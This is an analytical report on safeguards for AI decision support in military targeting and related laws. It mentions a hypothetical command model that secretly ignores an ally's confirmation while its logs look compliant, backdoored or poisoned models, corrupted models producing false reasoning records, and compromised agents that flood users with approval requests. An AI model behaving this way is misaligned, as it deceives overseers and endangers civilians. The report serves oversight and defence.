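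For strikes that allow enough time, Talbert recommends that different people find the target and authorise the attack, and that the screen hide the model's confidence until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment. Talbert also recommends that military rules specify when software must show alternative targets or competing explanations. Talbert concedes that separating the roles takes more staff and time, and that some of these measures would be impractical in missile defence, where people have only seconds.

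### How often different models make the same errors

Models from several vendors are less independent than the number of vendors suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also had highly correlated errors.

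Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a person whom one model wrongly rejects cannot count on another firm's model to correct the mistake.

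Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences.

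Estimates based on pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports tests of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but no method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved any of them.

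The results are similar for tasks closer to decision support. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. An intelligence office that consulted all three models would have learned little more than it would have from one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that a majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a dissenting model may be more useful as a reason for a person to investigate than as one vote among fifteen.

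When two models agree, they may both be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true. For some pairs, as many as 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. If two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

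When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. If two checks each miss 40% of attacks, that change would lower the share of attacks that both miss only from 24.6% to 22.2%. Replacing one of the checks with one that misses 20% would lower it to 15.1%, even with ρ still at 0.36. So a buyer may gain more from a more accurate second model than from one by a different maker.

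Mixing models still helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by twelve models and found that mixed groups shared fewer failures than groups from a single model. But majority voting brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers different vendor names weak evidence that models fail independently, because vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base model. It recommends measuring how often the models fail together, and again after every update.

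All of these experiments concern accidental errors. A second vendor may protect much better against an attack on one supplier. If an insider at one company plants a backdoor, another company's model is unlikely to contain it unless both models started from the same weights. A second vendor protects less against poisoned text on the public web, since both companies may have collected it.

### What exactly the officer approves

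Requiring several people to approve an action can fail when they all see the same false screen. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. At least three people had to approve each transfer from the wallet they robbed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers altered what these approvers saw. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, North Korean operatives had replaced code in the wallet provider's interface with code that affected only Bybit's wallets. The screen showed a routine transfer to the expected destination, while the approvals authorised something else.

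Requiring three approvals protects against one careless or dishonest employee. It gave no protection in the Bybit theft because the same interface misled all the approvers. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transaction with a different program on a separate, secure computer and comparing the resulting hash with the one on the approver's signing device. The theft did not involve AI, but an adversary who controls the officer's screen could mislead the officer in the same way.

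An approval also has to apply to one exact action. If the officer approves "site 3", an adversary could later change the coordinates stored under that name. To prevent this, the officer's device could sign a hash of the full order:

a = H(site ‖ coordinates ‖ weapon ‖ time window ‖ nonce)

The software that passes on the order would recompute the hash. If somebody had moved the coordinates by 300 metres, the hashes would differ and the software would block the order. The nonce keeps an adversary from reusing an approval.

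Existing software often lacks this protection. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examined ten systems for running AI agents, many of which ask a person before taking certain actions. In four of the eight systems it could test for this, the agent's action could change after the person had approved it. None of the seven systems tested for floods of approval requests limited how many an agent could send during a run, so a compromised agent could keep asking until a tired user agreed. The paper's design uses a gateway that the agent cannot alter. The gateway writes the description that the person sees, the person's phone signs a hash of the action, and the gateway carries out only that action.

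The signature does not show that the officer saw the action being signed, because an interface can display a harmless summary while the approver's key signs something else (Schrock, 2026, *Binding Deterministic Rendering and Display Attestations to Human-Authorization Receipts*). A separate device that generates its display directly from the data it signs would make this harder, because the adversary would have to compromise that device as well as the main screen. The officer also needs to see the coordinates on a map, since few people would notice a wrong digit in the numbers.

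Approvals can be easier to forge than this suggests. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a related proposal from Schrock's company, notes that operators typically record an approval as a click in a database they can change. An administrator could then add an approval that the officer never gave. A signature from a key on the officer's own device prevents this, unless someone steals the device and can unlock it. Both documents are drafts from a company with an interest in such products, and neither is an adopted standard.

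Even a perfectly displayed, bound and signed approval would not have saved the clinic. The officer would have seen the right building on the map and approved the same strike, still believing that the trucks carried rockets.

### The dispute over false confidence

Critics think these safeguards can make a system look safer than it is and shift the blame for its failures to the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Companies tell users to check an AI agent's work but rarely give them the means to do so. Users who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention, and long reliance on automation erodes the skills they need to notice an error. Talbert describes a similar danger in operations centres, where someone may accept a target because "The AI already checked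 that."

Technical records could also give false reassurance. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a hypothetical command system with secure login records and correctly encrypted messages. The system's model secretly disregards an ally's confirmation and moves towards a pre-emptive strike, while the records look compliant throughout.

Supporters of layered safeguards accept that each layer is incomplete. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining secure infrastructure, including tamper-proof logs, with audits of training data and tests of the finished model. They would add AI control, which means assuming that a model in use may be compromised, monitoring it and blocking harmful behaviour. They consider all four approaches underdeveloped, but argue that the combination covers weaknesses at every stage from development to use.

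The critics' case is strongest for live inputs and stored documents. Neither a signature nor an attestation detects the planted report, so a green "model verified" label beside the clinic's entry would be accurate but could still mislead the officer. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested, but they saw no security label, so the size of such a label's effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by showing the label to half of a group of officers and giving all of them some recommendations based on false reports.

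Supporters of the safeguards have the better argument about swapped weights and altered software. Anyone who can write to the server's storage can replace the model unless there is a signature check. This forces an attacker to obtain the signing key, corrupt the model before the developer signs it, or defeat the check. The check requires few resources, so it is worth having even if such attacks are rare.

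Whether a safeguard against one attack raises the cost of attacking the whole system depends on the adversary's other options. Suppose, using invented figures, that a signature check raises the cost of a model swap from $10,000 to $1 million, while planting a report costs $1,000. An adversary who only wants one clinic bombed would plant the report with or without the check. But each planted report needs a plausible story and affects only a few recommendations, whereas a swapped model can distort every ranking for months. A contractor's employee may also have access to the server but no way to plant a believable report. Blocking cheap technical attacks therefore limits how much damage can be done and how many people could do it.

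Records also make investigation easier, as supporters claim. Within days of the Bybit theft, an interim report traced it to a compromised computer belonging to one of the wallet provider's developers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. This gave the provider a specific weakness to fix, but only after the money was stolen.

How the safeguards affect blame depends on what the log contains. After the attack on the clinic, a log that held only the model's hash and the officer's click would show a sound model and a person who approved a terrible strike. A fuller log would show that the officer had opened both sources, that they supported the recommendation, and that the software offered no other information. If it also showed that the officer had two minutes for each site, investigators should question the commander who set that pace.

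## What do laws and military rules require?

None of the main rules on AI decision support sets a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation. The EU AI Act covers civilian systems such as the triage queue but not military ones. The main US directive on autonomy in weapons covers machines that attack targets but not software that only recommends targets.

A rule can require a result, such as an error rate below 1%; a procedure, such as an officer's approval for every strike; or only a document, such as a written policy. The difference matters because an officer can follow the approval procedure exactly and still fail to detect any false targets.

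### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of its duties apply to uses that it lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage and assessing whether people qualify for public benefits.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lives. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the match. Suppliers and users must generally keep logs for at least six months. Article 12 does not require a hash chain or an outside checkpoint, so a log that an administrator can edit could satisfy it.

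Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. A warning on the screen might be enough to comply. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for policing and migration. It does not expressly require a nurse to confirm each ranking in the triage queue. Beshane notes that logging can support human oversight but does not satisfy these articles by itself.

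Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring integrity protections. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. Where appropriate, the supplier must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model fail. The article doesn't mention signatures or attestation. It also sets no general minimum level, so technical standards and regulators will have to define how much protection is appropriate.

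These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Triage software can fall into both groups, so its date may depend on how regulators classify it. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A benefits office that installs scoring software in mid-2027 could therefore use it for three years before these duties apply.

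The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The strike list is therefore exempt. If the contractor adapted the same software to help a city plan its ambulance routes, the exemption would not cover that use.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It dates from 2012, and the 2023 revision left its core unchanged (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons,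 such as a missile that homes in on a target an operator has chosen.

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) lists other safeguards in the directive: the weapons must work as intended, operate within a limited area, allow people to stop them, and withstand manipulation by an adversary.

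"Appropriate levels" does not require a person to approve each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress.

Decision-support systems fall outside the directive because they shape the use of force without carrying it out, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain. So a drone that chooses one of three trucks by itself may need a senior review, while software that proposes a thousand buildings for attack does not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software linking the steps from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right.

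The law of war requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to verify a target, and to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. But what is feasible depends partly on time, so an officer with two minutes to check each site can do much less than one with an hour.

The directive may have changed since the summer of 2026, and a new version could differ from the 2023 text on any of these points. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

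It is also somewhat unclear which rules applied before June. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. Yet Gallego's June letter still treated the directive as the Pentagon's core policy.

Gallego feared that a rushed update would weaken testing and make manipulation easier. An adversary might corrupt a system so that it strikes an ally's troops or civilians, hoping that the ally will then close its bases to US forces. In the letter, Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations.

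### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it did not define human control or provide for inspections.

The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. Either country could still use AI to interpret satellite warnings, estimate an enemy's intentions or rank possible responses. Suppose warning software wrongly reports five incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president would fully control the decision but could still start a nuclear war because of the false report. Something similar nearly happened in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

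A White House framework from the same year went further. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), it prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a person from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover some warning and analysis. But Trump's June order rescinded the national security memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with the memorandum's "associated guidance". The order therefore seems to have withdrawn this rule, although the classified annex it called for may contain a replacement.

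### Security rules and guidance

The June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. For the strike list, this would prohibit a contractor from secretly replacing the model. A contract clause gives the government grounds to punish the contractor afterwards, but detecting the replacement would require something like a signature check on the server or attestation.

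The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence agencies until early October to write baseline security practices and standard methods for testing AI. These go to White House officials for review, and some test methods may remain classified.

In Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress had already set up a Pentagon team to assess and oversee AI models and required it to develop a standard assessment framework. Because the framework concerns models rather than weapons, it could cover decision support even if Directive 3000.09 does not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before the framework is ready.

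The most specific requests for signed models and verified data are all voluntary. They came from the NSA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and their partners in 2025, and from the G7 in 2026. NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks does not require anyone to sign a model either.

### What each rule demands

| Rule | Legal force | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | A procedure: automatic logging | Whether anyone can secretly edit the log |
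| EU AI Act, Article 14 | As above | A procedure: design for human oversight | How many errors the overseer catches |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | As above | A result: appropriate accuracy and security; a document stating the accuracy | What level is appropriate |
| Law of war | Binding on all sides in a war | A procedure: feasible precautions before an attack | How much time a commander must allow |
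| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Binding within the Pentagon | A procedure: design, testing and review of weapons | Decision-support systems |
| Section 1533 | Binding on the Pentagon | A document: an assessment framework, and a team to write it | Whether a poor assessment stops a model's use |
| June 2026 memorandum | Binding on US agencies | A result: no secret changes to military AI; documents on security and testing | How to detect a change |
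| US-China statement | Political commitment | A result: human control of the nuclear decision | Warning and analysis |
| NSA and allied guidance | Voluntary | A procedure: sign and verify data or models | Whether anyone follows it |

### Proposals for decision support

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make four recommendations to the Pentagon:

1. Extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. The military would name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. The system would keep logs and a readable record of the model's reasoning, and lawyers would review it as a "means or method of warfare".
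2. Fund research on reliability and security. This includes automated tools for finding tampering, a secure data centre for running and adapting models, and realistic exercises that put the software under time pressure.
3. Set standards for purchases. Suppliers would have to show that a system resists manipulation and follows its operators' intent. The standards could also require readable reasoning that faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.
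4. Train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise how these systems fail.

The first recommendation would change the most, because it would limit the pace of strikes. In a June 2026 court filing, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. At that rate of 500 targets a day, reviewing each target for ten minutes at three stages would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 officers working eight-hour shifts. An armed force could provide those officers, but if it did not, it would have to strike fewer targets or shorten the reviews.

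A readable record of reasoning is a weaker safeguard against an attack, because a corrupted model can write a false record. Requiring the record to match the model's actual reasoning would solve this only if the buyer could check that it did.

According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), both chambers of Congress were considering related measures in their fiscal year 2027 defence bills in mid-2026. Section 1524 of the House bill would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force. This would close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identified. The updated policy would have to cover human responsibility, audit records, testing, training and people's ability to intervene.

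Section 1647 of the Senate bill would cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system's use of force and understand the circumstances in which it operates. Training would include how to question and override the software. The Pentagon would test systems, including their resistance to interference, in realistic conditions and keep a central record of failures. The House and Senate usually pass a compromise bill in December or January, so the final law could omit any of these provisions.

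Few of the proposals require a measurable result, though Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill came closest. It would have banned autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but it allowed a waiver if the weapon's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. Maven's early software would have failed such a test because it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The Senate's defence bill kept the ban but dropped the waiver, which makes the ban stricter but also removes the error-rate test.

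*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a rule that would suspend an AI system from similar missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, until an independent review of the data and approvals. After the Minab strike, such a rule could have required the Pentagon to stop using Maven for comparable targets while investigators checked the database. An enemy could exploit the rule by staging evidence of civilian deaths, so the credibility test would have to be quick and hard to fool.

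### The dispute over human approval

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names decision-support systems among the technologies that are changing how armed forces behave. It lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

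One of the five, Joe Chapa, had argued in 2024 that people should stop using the phrase "human in the loop". DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, develops the argument with the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if it means the whole drive, because the driver steers and decides when to switch the system on, but merely watches if the loop means only the control of speed. The strike list has the same ambiguity, because the officer is in the loop when approving a site but not when the software discards the other 390.

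DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement and encourages policymakers to add a person at the end instead of considering the earlier stages. DiNapoli would replace it with "meaningful human control", established through various means from a system's development to its use.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill introduced in July, as an effort to have people make the final decision on lethal force. But the bill's text, as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", a commander who oversees an operation without approving each strike might comply. The article argues that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last".

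Pentagon officials have opposed a fixed rule mainly because of speed. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, told senators that people should supervise some systems instead of approving each step, and make only the key moral decisions themselves. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 that keeping a person in the loop for every autonomous decision was no longer possible. According to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued more broadly to senators in spring 2026 that the United States has to stay ahead, and he named targeting among the areas where AI gives it an advantage. The June memorandum likewise blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI.

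Some supporters of stricter rules accept part of this argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) acknowledges a serious case for military autonomy because AI can process information faster than any human team. It also warns that human supervision can turn into rubber-stamping.

The argument for acting quickly is strongest for defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could lead to deaths. It is much weaker for a building that has been in a target database for years. Delaying that strike by an hour would rarely mean losing the target, and it would give staff time to look at a recent photograph. A rule could therefore require a minimum review time for planned strikes on fixed sites and exempt urgent defence. The Senate bill moves in this direction by dividing systems into two risk tiers, each with its own required level of human judgment.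 But Just Security found that the Senate proposals do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs.
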